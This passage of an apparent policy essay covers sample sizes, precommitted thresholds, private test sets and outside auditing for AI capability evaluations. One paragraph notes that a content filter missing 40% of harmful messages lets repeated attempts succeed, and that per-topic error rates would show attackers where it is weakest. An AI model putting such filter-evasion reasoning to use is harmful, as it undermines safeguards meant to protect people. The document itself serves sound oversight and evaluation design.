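A company with only 50 tasks near the threshold can still publish that count and the resulting bound with almost no extra work. Readers need the bound even more when it is very wide.

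More tasks are worth buying when the result is close to the threshold. Suppose a model's true success rate is 42%, below the 50% line. With 50 tasks, the company adds safeguards if the model solves 20 or more, which happens about 67% of the time. With 500 tasks, the cut-off is 232, and the chance of needless safeguards falls to about 3%. If needless safeguards cost the company $10 million, the extra 450 tasks save $6.4 million on average, so each is worth up to about $14,000. For model A, with a success rate near 4%, the extra tasks would be worth almost nothing.

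The company won't know the true rate beforehand, so it could start with 50 tasks and buy more only if the first result is close. It should commit to that plan before testing. Otherwise it could keep adding tasks after every worrying result and stop at the first reassuring one.

The exam Standards allow less precision when other evidence supports a decision or when a mistake is easy to correct. By that reasoning, 50 tasks might be enough for a model that the company can withdraw from its own servers. That number would be much harder to accept for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company could not withdraw it.

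### Leaks and misuse

If a company publishes its test tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. But it can publish the number of tasks, how it chose them and the results while keeping the tasks private. In its speaker tests, NIST gives teams the recordings without the answers. The teams run their own systems, send in the scores and agree not to listen to the recordings. A developer testing a language model would similarly have to promise not to use the prompts for training, and testers could replace some of the tasks after each round.

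Private tasks make it harder for readers to judge whether a test is any good. A company could help by publishing tasks once it no longer relies on them, unless they would help someone build a weapon.

Detailed results could also help people misuse a model. If a filter misses 40% of harmful messages and the misses are independent, somebody who makes three attempts has a 78% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers could learn from the published 40% figure that repeated attempts are likely to work, although many of them would soon find that out by trying. Error rates for each topic would be more useful to them, because they would show which topics the filter handles worst. A company could therefore publish the overall rates and give the breakdown by topic only to auditors.

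### Who sets the line

A company that sets its own threshold can move it when a model comes too close. It can also change the cost ratio, the prior or the set of threshold-level tasks. Reporting how the result depends on these choices makes such changes easier to notice, but doesn't prevent them.

Fixing the rule in advance would help, because developers could not then choose the values that make their system look best. NIST does this by publishing its costs and base rates before teams submit their scores, though it revises the values between rounds. Sadjadi and colleagues report that the 2021 test used base rates of 1% and 5%, while the 2024 test used 1% and 0.5%. That change raised β from 19 to 199 at one of the two operating points, so false alarms counted about ten times as much relative to misses. An AI company could follow the same practice by publishing a dated rule, applying any revision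 only to the next model, and reporting that model's result under both versions.

A fixed rule can also commit a company to a faulty test, so the company could allow exceptions but publish the original result and the reason for each exception.

Outside auditors could read the transcripts, see the details that are too sensitive to publish, and check that the company wrote its rule before testing. NIST has an advantage as an auditor because it doesn't sell the systems it scores. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient. An auditor who only reruns the company's tests with the same tools will repeat any error those tools cause.

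It would be better for the auditor to bring its own tasks and tools. If B's true success rate is 60%, two sets of 50 tasks should lead to the same decision more than 99% of the time under the 20-task cut-off, so a disagreement would suggest a fault in one of the tests or a real difference between them. If a model's true rate is 40%, the two sets would disagree about half the time by chance, so the company and the auditor would do better to pool their results.
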